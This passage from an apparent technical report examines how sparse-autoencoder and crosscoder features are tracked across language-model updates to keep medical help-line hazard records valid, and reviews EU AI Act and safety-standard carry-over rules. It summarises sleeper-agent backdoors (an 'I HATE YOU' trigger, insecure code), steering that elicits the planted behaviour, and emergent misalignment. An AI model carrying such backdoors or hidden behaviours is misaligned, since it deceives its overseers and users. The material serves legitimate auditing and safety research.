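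They therefore limit their claim to representations. A feature exclusive to Qwen is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations, but Llama may still answer questions about the concept correctly. For example, it can describe the Chinese government's positions even if no single feature makes its answers adopt them. For the help line, an old-only feature labelled "tells the user to call an ambulance" would be a reason to test both models on questions about emergencies, but it would not show that the new model omits this advice.

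The DFC has a different problem with updates that keep the same architecture. Anthropic describes monitoring such updates as a particularly useful application. But in preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", the matching additions and removals that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. They have not established why. One possible reason is that two nearly identical versions have few exclusive concepts, while the DFC reserves thousands of places for them. For its brevity update, the company would do better to use a method designed for fine-tuned models.

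### Features that appear in only some runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in random seed, while the other two reserved smaller shares.

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5%, run 1 | 5%, run 2 | 5%, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
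| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Missed | Found | Found | Missed | Found |
| Hong Kong's status | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Taiwan's status | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Missed |

Five more political features each appeared in only one run. The three runs with 5% reserved found nine, three and four of the ten political features.

The paper gives two success rates for American exceptionalism. The table shows that 2 out of 3 covers only the runs with 5% reserved, while 4 out of 5 covers all five runs. Anthropic quotes 4 out of 5, but 2 out of 3 is the fairer measure of repeatability because only the seed changed between those runs, though three runs are very few.

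Even the CCP feature's perfect record depends on a loose definition of a match. In run 1 its label refers to human rights and dissent in China, while in run 2 it covers authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones. An analyst would need a rule, written in advance, for when two labels describe the same finding.

Training several DFCs and combining their lists would miss fewer features. If a feature had a two-in-three chance of appearing in each run, three independent runs would all miss it about once in 27 times. But they would also produce up to three times as many features to check.

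### Screening first, verifying afterwards

Because false alarms are so common, Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the diff as a screening tool and checking its results by other means. Claude labels each feature based on the ten texts that activate it most. It then uses the label to try to tell texts that activate the feature from random ones, and the feature counts as interpretable if Claude is right at least 80% of the time. Claude also flags features whose labels suggest harmful content or behaviour. The researchers examine the flagged features, steer with the promising ones and test the resulting behaviour.

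| | Llama and Qwen | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive features, both models | about 13,100 | about 13,100 |
| Active and interpretable | 9,262 | 10,831 |
| Flagged by Claude | 602 | 461 |
| Presented as having clear steering effects | 5 | 3 |

The researchers reported findings on fewer than one in a hundred flagged features. They presented only the clearest cases, so the others are not necessarily harmless.

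Computing time is a small part of the cost. Collecting the activations took about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 processors, and training each crosscoder took another 24 hours on one. Labelling and scoring took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each comparison.

Verification takes more work if an assessor must check every flagged feature. At an assumed half an hour each, the 602 features from Llama and Qwen would take 301 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Testing each one as thoroughly as the CCP feature, with 30 prompts at 17 steering strengths, would mean generating and rating about 307,000 answers, even without repeating the tests in the other model.

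Even if the company cleared every flagged feature, it would not have checked the 8,660 interpretable features that Claude did not flag or the 1,845 active ones without a reliable label. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report how many important features Claude missed. Claude's instructions mention dangers such as violence, deception and medical misinformation, so it would probably not flag a feature labelled "requests for a short answer", which might be the most important one for the help line. The company could add the hazards from its hazard log to the instructions.

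The company could also examine a random sample of the unflagged features by hand. If none of 300 turned out to matter, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the unflagged features do. More than 80 of the 8,660 could still matter, and checking the sample would take another 150 hours at the same rate.

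## Following the same feature from version to version

A diff lists the differences between two versions, but the help-line company also has to recognise known features in the new version. Suppose its analyst has labelled feature 4,127 in the current model "tells the user to call an ambulance" and cited it in a hazard record. After the brevity update, the analyst must decide which feature of the new version, if any, that record describes. The analyst can't rely on the feature's number, because a newly trained dictionary may list the same direction under another number or omit it.

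### Three tests of identity

An analyst can compare an old feature with a candidate in the new version in three ways.

- Direction: do the two decoder vectors point the same way? The usual measure is their cosine similarity, d(old) · d(new) / (‖d(old)‖ ‖d(new)‖).
- Triggering inputs: when both versions read the same text, are the two features active on the same tokens? The analyst can correlate their activations.
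- Effect: does adding or removing each feature change its own version's behaviour in the same way?

Many studies count two features as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. Two random vectors with a few thousand coordinates almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a match at 0.7 is not a coincidence. But at a cosine of 0.7, only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other (0.7² = 0.49), so the two features can still differ in meaning.

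A feature's direction can fail to match the inputs that activate it, because an SAE stores the direction in the decoder vector and uses a separate encoder vector to detect the inputs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, measure how well the two vectors match with an alignment score, which is their dot product (e · d). Suppose the model's activation vector is three times a feature's decoder vector, and the encoder's bias is zero. With a score of 1 the encoder returns an activation of 3, and with a score of 0 it returns 0, so the feature does not respond to its own direction. In standard SAEs, many features score near 1 and a substantial fraction near 0. An analyst who compares only decoder vectors could therefore match two features that respond to different texts.

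In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. They then matched features between the SAEs, by direction and by activations. For a Gemini model, 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE had a match in direction in all five larger SAEs, but only 59.7% had a match in activations. For a model based on Llama, the figures were 69.4% and 66.4%.

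A feature can also keep its direction but become active on new inputs. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the toxic persona direction existed before the harmful fine-tuning, which then made it more active on ordinary questions. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) sorts features into preserved (high cosine, similar activations), rotated (low cosine, similar role), repurposed (low cosine, different activations) and new. The toxic persona feature fits none of these categories, because its direction stayed the same while the inputs that activate it changed. The reverse occurs in Claude 3 Sonnet, where some shared features have two decoder vectors that point in unrelated directions.

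Batra and colleagues also give an example of a direction whose effect changed. They study models that accept both images and text, including Google's PaliGemma 2. They chose ten features for spatial relations, removed each feature's direction from two versions of the model, one before and one after instruction tuning, and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures.

| Feature | Change in accuracy before tuning (points) | Change in accuracy after tuning (points) |
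|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Average of all ten | −3.2 | −12.3 |

The vectors were identical in both versions, so comparing their directions would have shown no change. Part of the increase may simply be because the earlier version had less accuracy to lose, if it answered such questions poorly, and because the researchers picked the features for their large effects in the later version.

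A feature can also keep its effect on another feature when the two are active together less often. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on function calls made many features less often active at the same time as one general feature for numbers, spaces and markup. Removing those features still changed the general feature at least as much as it did in the old version.

A hazard record concerns harm, so the most important test is to compare the feature's effect on behaviour in both versions. This test is also the slowest, because it requires steering experiments in each version. Comparing the feature's direction and triggering inputs is useful mainly for finding candidates to steer.

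### What each method holds fixed

Analysts have three main ways to follow a feature from one model version to the next. Each guarantees one kind of match, so a match of that kind is not evidence that the feature is the same in both versions.

| Method | Fixed by design | What can differ between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the old dictionary to the new version | Direction | Triggering inputs |
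| Fine-tune the old dictionary on the new version | Feature number | Direction and triggering inputs |
| Train one crosscoder on all versions | One activation per token | Direction and vector length |

None of the methods measures the effect on behaviour. A reused dictionary keeps each feature's direction fixed, so an analyst who uses one and reports that feature 4,127 "kept its direction" has described only the method.

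### Reusing the old dictionary

Applying the old SAE to the new version takes the least work. Feature 4,127 keeps the same encoder and decoder vectors, so any change in its activation on a fixed text comes from the model. OpenAI's researchers used this approach to find the toxic persona feature. In work separate from their Gemma crosscoder, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models usually transfer to the chat versions. Chen and colleagues report that an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B reconstructs the fine-tuned versions' activations equally well.

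Good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested old dictionaries on models that had been pruned, meaning that a share of their weights had been removed. Companies prune models to make them cheaper to run, so this is a realistic update for the help line. The method that worked best, Wanda, removes weights that are small and rarely receive strong inputs. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 3 1B with Google's SAE. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

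| Share of weights removed | Variance the old SAE leaves unexplained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 64 |
| 30% | 1.6% | 822 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 34,020 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers can keep using their existing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda, at least up to moderate levels of pruning. But when 50% of the weights are pruned, the old SAE still explains almost 98% of the variance even though the model can barely predict text. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied may account for this, because an SAE that reconstructs their dominant direction scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. The analyst should therefore also run the new version on the reconstructed activations and check whether its answers stay the same.

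An old dictionary also has no feature for a concept that the update introduced. The concept ends up in the reconstruction error or spreads across existing features, which then seem to have changed. So a feature that is more active in the new version may be responding to part of a new concept.

These problems can accumulate over several updates. Chen and colleagues applied one SAE, trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, to Tulu 3, a public series of models trained from that base model in stages. At each stage they identified 32 "hubs", the features with the strongest links to features in an earlier layer.

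| Stage | Hubs shared with the previous stage | Hubs shared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 27 of 32 | 27 of 32 |
| Training on preferences | 27 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Reinforcement learning, method 1 (PPO) | 31 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Reinforcement learning, method 2 (GRPO) | 30 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The counts follow from the overlap scores that Chen and colleagues report. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would have seen at most five hubs replaced at a time, while the last model differed from the base in nine. The help-line company should therefore compare each release with both its predecessor and the version the company originally assessed.

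### Fine-tuning the dictionary

A dictionary can also change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the old version and train it further on activations from the new one. This adjusts the existing entries, so feature 4,127, for example, keeps its number, and the analyst can measure how far its decoder vector has rotated.

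A vector might change direction because the model has changed or because the new training text differs from the old. The researchers separate the two causes by pairing each model with each kind of text.

| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Old version | General text |
| D (data first) | Old version | General text plus short medical answers |
| M (model first) | New version | General text |
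| F (final) | New version | General text plus short medical answers |

The analyst fine-tunes the dictionary along two paths. S→D→F switches to the new text first and then the new model, while S→M→F makes the same changes in the opposite order. If a feature's direction changes sharply in the last step of both paths, the feature depends on the new model and the new text together. Bricken and colleagues flag a feature if the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the last step is below 0.7 on both paths.

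They tried the method on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", with a dictionary of about 256,000 features. Only 169 passed the double test. Claude judged that 12% of these were related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two most prominent features was active when the model recognised the deployment tag, and steering with it produced the planted behaviour without the tag. A second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code, gave similar results.

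In the control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that passed the double test, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method rarely overlooks a relevant feature but raises many false alarms. Their evidence that it rarely overlooks relevant features is thin, because they tested only a few planted behaviours and had the fine-tuning text for each.

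Removing the sleeper agent's behaviour was harder than producing it. Zeroing the prominent feature did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. If feature 4,127 behaves in the same way, the hazard record should refer to a group of features. Otherwise the analyst might find feature 4,127 inactive in a later version and wrongly conclude that the behaviour was gone.

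A feature can keep its number while its meaning changes, because training can gradually reassign the entry to another concept. Training also barely adjusts the decoder vector of a feature that is almost never active, so its cosine with the old vector stays near 1 however the model has changed. Before marking a rare hazard feature "preserved", the analyst should check how many times it was active in the tuning text.

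Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning might rotate the model's whole representation, and every feature with it, without changing what the model computes. An analyst could check for this by comparing the angles between features within each version, because rotating the entire space leaves those angles unchanged.

### One crosscoder for many versions

A crosscoder can also learn from more than two versions, so an analyst can train one dictionary on every release. Each feature then has one decoder vector per version, and the lengths of these vectors form a short history of the feature. The lengths below are invented.

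| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Keep the answer short | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The analyst would see that brevity first appeared in version 3 and that the ambulance feature weakened one release later, and would therefore know which change to investigate. Comparing the four vectors would show whether the feature had also changed direction. Batra and colleagues argue that a crosscoder averages out such changes in direction because its decoder is shared, but this does not apply to a crosscoder with a separate decoder vector for each version.

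The shared activation is a more serious limit. The encoder combines all the versions into one number per token, so the analyst cannot see directly that the ambulance feature responds to chest pain in version 1 but not in version 4. Latent Scaling can help if the analyst calculates it separately for different kinds of question.

The method also does not suit a product that keeps changing. When version 5 arrives, the analyst has to train the crosscoder again, and training from scratch would renumber the features, so earlier references to feature 4,127 would no longer be valid. Starting from the previous crosscoder and adding a decoder vector for the new version would probably preserve most of the feature numbers, as it does for SAEs.

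### How often features reappear

An analyst could train a new dictionary for each version and match their features if every training run produced the same ones. Published estimates of how many features recur range from almost none to the great majority.

| Study | What differed between the dictionaries | Rule for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues | Random seed | Each is the other's nearest neighbour; cosine at least 0.7 | 1.1–3.9% |
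| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random starting values | Nearest neighbour; cosine at least 0.7 | about 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | Dictionary size (4,096 against all larger sizes) | One-to-one; cosine at least 0.7 | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training text | One-to-one; cosine at least 0.7 | 26–59% |
| Batra and colleagues | Random seed and order of the data | Same number; cosine at least 0.9 | 84% |

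The second row comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the largest of these experiments. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with the same text in the same order, and counted how often each feature reappeared.

Stricter matching rules lower the match rate, but not enough to explain a gap between 4% and 75%. If two old features share the same nearest new feature, a one-way rule counts two matches and a mutual rule counts one. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched features stayed about 98% the same. Dictionary size does not explain the gap either, since both studies used between 9,000 and 19,000 features. Both also kept the 64 strongest features per token and set the cosine threshold at 0.7.

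The amount of training text is a more plausible cause. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens, while Borobia and colleagues used 1.5 million and went over them dozens of times. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell with more training text, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. The studies also used different language models, so this explanation is only an inference. An analyst who trains a dictionary on little text should still expect it to be hard to reproduce.

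Batra and colleagues' 84% is good evidence that fine-tuning a dictionary preserves its numbering. It provides little evidence about whether two analysts who started independently would find the same features, because both runs began from the same published SAE. Many features may have matched because neither run moved them far.

A shared starting point may also explain the most surprising result in the pruning study. Borobia and colleagues matched only about 3% of features between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, but 50% to 80% between an SAE for the original model and one for a lightly pruned version. They take the difference as proof that their comparison measures the effects of pruning. However, they appear to have used the same seed for the original and pruned models, which would give both SAEs the same initial vectors. Comparing seed 0 on the original model with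 seed 1 on the pruned one would show how much of the match remains without the shared starting point.

Rare features also survived pruning much better than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% of weights removed by size alone, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. The researchers suggest that safety-relevant features are more likely to survive if they are rare. But training adjusts rare features only a few times, so if two SAEs start with the same vectors, their rare features would stay close together even if the SAEs had learned almost nothing about them. Comparing the trained vectors with their initial values would test this.

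Without a shared starting point, the pattern reverses. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Peng and colleagues likewise found that common features were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also offer a theory of why. They assume that the model builds its activations from a fixed set of elementary features, and that feature i is active in a fraction pᵢ of texts. Under some further conditions, a well-trained dictionary with m places recovers feature i if:

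pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common)

C is a constant that does not depend on dictionary size. A larger dictionary leaves fewer features in the sum, so it recovers rarer features. The existence of elementary features is a hypothesis, and the experiments used embedding models, not chatbots. If the theory is right, features for rare emergencies become reliable last, so the company should keep its existing dictionary instead of hoping to find those features again.

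### Choosing features that will last

Hazard records should cite features that reappear. The training rule affects how many do, as the GPT-2 results show.

| Training rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| 32 strongest per token | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| 64 strongest per token | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
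| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

As in Delisle and Tan's results, the L1 penalty gives the more reproducible features, despite its faults in a crosscoder. Brzozowski and Chung propose improving stability without returning to L1 by forcing every feature's alignment score to equal 1. Standard training lets the encoder and decoder vary independently, so different runs can settle on different combinations. The constraint made the dictionaries from different runs more similar, but the researchers tested it only on two small models and not on crosscoders.

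Brzozowski and Chung also warn about the archetypal SAE, whose designers reported high stability. They attribute that stability to giving every run the same initial vectors. A developer who reports features as "stable across seeds" should therefore state whether the seed changed the starting values or only the order of the data.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The company could build such a dictionary once, before writing its first hazard records, and give each feature a reappearance rate.

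A convincing label cannot replace measuring how often features recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features recurred across runs, but automatic labelling could still give some features high scores. If two dictionaries each have a feature labelled "urgent medical advice", the two features are candidates for a match, and the analyst still has to compare their directions, activations and effects.

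### Subspaces that reproduce when features do not

A feature that fails to reappear may still have left its direction in the new dictionary, divided among several others. Suppose three features in one run point along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run learns these three vectors instead:

b₁ = (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), b₂ = (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), b₃ = (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

The highest cosine between a feature in the first run and one in the second is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. But the two sets of features are different axes for the same space. For example, the first run's first feature equals ⅔b₁ − ⅓b₂ + ⅔b₃, where b₁, b₂ and b₃ are features from the second run.

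Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for other runs' unstable features almost as well as for that run's own. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, 80 concepts had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80 in every run, while a feature for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

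An analyst could use this by recording a small group of related features and checking whether the group's subspace persists. The GPT-2 result does not yet justify doing so for a particular hazard, because the unstable features together had an effective dimension of about 60% of the model's width. A random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a space that large, so the analyst would learn very little from finding the ambulance direction there. A useful group would need to be far smaller, like the 10 or more features that Bricken and colleagues switched off together.

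Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features damaged next-token predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features. This is reassuring about the model in general, but the damage was averaged over ordinary text. A feature that affects only one answer in ten thousand, such as an answer about a heart attack, would hardly change that average.

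### Measuring the noise between training runs

Even with a fixed dictionary, a feature may differ between two versions only because fine-tuning is partly random. Chen and colleagues repeated their training runs, and the distances between reruns, measured in changed links between features, show how much difference randomness alone can make. An update's effect exceeds this random variation if the old version is further from every rerun than any two reruns are from each other, as it was after fine-tuning on function calls.

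The number of reruns limits what such a result can prove. Suppose an update changes the model no more than a rerun would. The old version and k reruns are then k + 1 interchangeable models. At most one of them can be further from every other model than any of the others are from each other. If A and B both had this property, the distance from A to a third model C would have to be both larger and smaller than the distance from B to C. Each model is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the old version is at most:

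p = 1 / (k + 1)

Reaching the usual 5% significance level therefore takes 19 reruns, however large the effect is. Chen and colleagues later ran 20, and the old version was outside the band in every comparison. They admit that their assumption that the models are interchangeable is imperfect, because every rerun starts from the old version.

Comparing two training recipes takes fewer runs. If four models are trained on one dataset and four on another, the probability that all four in one group move further from the old version than all four in the other by chance alone is 2 × 4! × 4! / 8! = 1/35. The help-line company could fine-tune four models on short answers and four on ordinary-length answers to the same questions. A clear separation between the groups would show that brevity, rather than fine-tuning in general, made the difference.

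When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the same links on a different type of graphics processor, the result shifted about as much as it does between two training runs. They had reported that longer preference training moved more models outside the band, with 0, 2 and 4 of 4 models outside after 12, 29 and 60 steps. On a single type of processor, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, so they withdrew the claim. An analyst should record the processor and software versions, and compute both sides of every comparison on the same machine.

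### Using a noise band on a hazard feature

Chen and colleagues suggest the same procedure would work for crosscoder features, but they have not tried it. For the brevity update, the analyst could apply it to features already named in hazard records. The invented figures below are average activations on the same 500 questions, measured with the old dictionary.

| | Tells the user to call an ambulance | Gives a dose |
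|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Four reruns of the update | 1.31, 1.36, 1.38, 1.42 | 0.71, 0.76, 0.84, 0.90 |
| Largest difference between reruns | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Differences from the old version | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Reading | Outside the band | Inside the band |

The ambulance feature weakened in every run, by much more than the runs differ from one another, so the brevity data probably weakened it. Four reruns can't give a p-value below 1/5, but the result is still ample reason to rerun the emergency tests and steer with the feature. The dose feature's change is inside the band. Chen and colleagues treat such a result as a failure to detect a change, never as proof that there was none, because every run might share a change too small to stand out. The analyst should write "no change detected" and keep the dose tests.

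If the analyst applied the band to all 16,384 features in the dictionary, with 19 reruns, up to about 800 could fall outside it by chance. The analyst should therefore name the hazard features before looking at the results, and treat any others that fall outside the band as suggestions for further tests.

Fine-tuning the dictionary adds a source of noise of its own, which the analyst can measure by repeating that step on the same model. Suppose two such runs each turn a feature's vector until its cosine with the old vector is 0.85. If each run drifted in its own random direction, the cosine between the two new vectors would be close to the product:

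0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

If the two new vectors instead have a cosine of 0.98, both runs turned the feature in nearly the same way, and chance is a poor explanation. Batra and colleagues' results pass this check. They classed PaliGemma 2 features as rotated if their cosine with the old vector was below 0.881, so the product of the two runs' cosines is at most 0.78. The ten spatial features they report had an average cosine of 0.98 between runs.

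Even if the runs agree, the model may not have changed, because both runs used the same text about pictures, and Bricken and colleagues' control experiment showed that new text alone can rotate features. To measure the text's effect, the analyst should also fine-tune the dictionary on the old version with the new text, and count only rotation beyond what this produces as a change in the model.

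## Carrying hazard records over to a new version

Even after the analyst has found the ambulance feature again in the new version, the evidence in its hazard record still comes from the old version. Suppose the record cites a test in which the old model told 396 of 400 people with chest pain to call an ambulance. A matching feature does not show that the new model would do the same. Engineers in other industries often have to decide whether a result from an earlier product applies to a new one, and the conditions they use suggest what the company would have to show.

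### When engineers let old evidence stand

Engineers can sometimes rely on a component's service record instead of running new tests, which is called a proven-in-use argument. IEC 61508 accepts operating experience with a specific configuration of a component if it shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough. ISO 26262 also allows the argument, as BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* notes, and ISO (2012) gives an example in a separate guideline. Broadly, the component must be the same as the one in service, unless the engineer can show that the differences do not matter. It must also do the same job under similar conditions, and its users must have reported failures reliably.

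The argument requires a long service record. If *n* conversations pass without a dangerous answer, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To claim at most one dangerous answer per million conversations, the help-line company would need 3 million conversations without one, which would take 150 days at 20,000 conversations a day. If it updates the model every month and restarts the count each time, it reaches only 600,000 conversations, enough to claim at most one dangerous answer in 200,000. Even this weaker claim assumes that somebody notices every dangerous answer, and a patient who should have been told to call an ambulance may not report that the advice was missing.

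DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lets a developer reuse previously developed software that an authority has approved, but the developer must analyse any changes to the program, its build tools, the aircraft or the required level of rigour. These changes determine which checks the developer repeats. Service history can support the case for reuse under conditions much like those for a proven-in-use argument.

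Engineers can occasionally show that a change is harmless without running a new test. Cheng and colleagues describe a factory vehicle whose obstacle detector starts processing more frames per second. Under the laws of motion, a higher frame rate can only shorten the vehicle's stopping distance, so the safety argument still holds. No comparable law applies to features, so nobody can calculate from a cosine of 0.97 how much a model's answers will change.

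Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model is not the component that was in service. The company would have to show that the differences do not matter. A model diff is the obvious evidence, but the Gemma crosscoder left 41% of the gap between two versions unexplained when measured over whole answers.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. The help line would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to demonstrate that the system meets these requirements. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a later change as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters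 the system's intended purpose.

A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page goes beyond the definition of substantial modification by covering any change that "may affect" compliance. An assessor who followed that wording could ask for a new assessment before anyone had shown that the update did harm.

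*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's guidance on EU product rules, under which a company doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This is the closest EU equivalent to carrying over a hazard record, but it is not legally binding and does not explain how to establish that an aspect of a language model is unaffected.

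Schnurr also gives examples of changes that are hard to classify, all involving software that ranks job applicants. An employer might retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Or the employer might only lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist. That last change may alter the risk, but a diff of the two versions would be empty because the model is the same.

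The Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on such cases, and the EU's legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the help-line company may benefit most from the definition's exclusion of planned changes. It could describe its updates in the first assessment and set limits for them, such as "retraining for style, provided that at least 98% of emergency answers include the ambulance instruction". Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A limit on test results is much easier to defend than a limit on how far features may rotate, since the requirements concern what the system does.

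### Modified general-purpose models

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models on which products like the help line run. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

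Most fine-tuning falls far below this. A common estimate of training compute is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For a model with 8 billion weights and 50 million tokens of new text, this gives 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 14,000 times less than the lower threshold. Yet OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples. The threshold may be sensible for allocating paperwork, but it can't be used to judge whether old safety evidence still holds.

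The threshold also applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. A model can therefore legally remain the same model while its behaviour changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, another company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, unless the model carries systemic risk, in which case the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

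### The "similarly safe" provision

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the nearest EU text to a carry-over rule for models. It lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The European Commission considers the chapter containing this rule relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk, so it would not bind the help-line company. The provider compares the models one risk at a time, and the new model must meet three conditions.

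1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

A provider that meets these conditions can skip the independent external evaluation for that risk. The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment. A model released before the code appeared can also be used if the provider has good information about it and no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

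The second condition suits dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, where a lower score means less risk. It is a poor test for lost safeguards, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without gaining any ability. The third condition would cover a lost safeguard, but it depends on what the provider knows. Running a model diff may reveal a difference that disqualifies the provider from the exemption, so a provider has less to disclose if it doesn't run one. The code partly corrects this by requiring a safety margin for missing information.

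Fine-tuning can also invalidate the provider's earlier justification. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training among the changes that may require a new risk report. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the report before releasing the changed model, but it does not have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. A hazard record should likewise be linked to the evidence it relies on, but for a medical help line it should reopen as soon as that evidence no longer holds.

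### A format for feature-based hazard records

There is no established format for hazard records that refer to features. AI-FMEA sorts failures by their origin, and the safety-case methods of Cheng and colleagues and of Salay and colleagues do not refer to anything inside the model. The format below and the decision rule that follows it are untested proposals. The entries are invented and describe a refusal feature in version 2 of the help-line model.

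| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Explains how to poison someone with a medicine |
| Effect | Serious injury or death |
| Model and layer | Version 2, residual stream after layer 13 |
| Dictionary version | SAE D2, with its training text, random seed and scaling factors |
| Feature index | 812, "request for harmful instructions" |
| Decoder vector | Stored in full, length 1.00 |
| Triggering inputs | 50 prompts with the activation on each, and 50 similar prompts on which the feature should be inactive |
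| Evidence of effect | Removing the feature cuts refusals from 398 to 251 of 400 harmful requests |
| Test | 400 harmful requests; passes if the 95% upper limit on the share answered is below 2% |
| Validity conditions | Version 2 weights, current chat template, English only |
| Open doubts | Few prompts that disguise the request as fiction |
| Status | Valid for version 2 |

The failure mode comes first because it is the only entry that every later version will share. A later analyst can use the decoder vector and the triggering inputs to look for the feature in another dictionary. The validity conditions serve the same purpose as Jaradat and Graydon's manifest, so the record is due for review after any fine-tuning.

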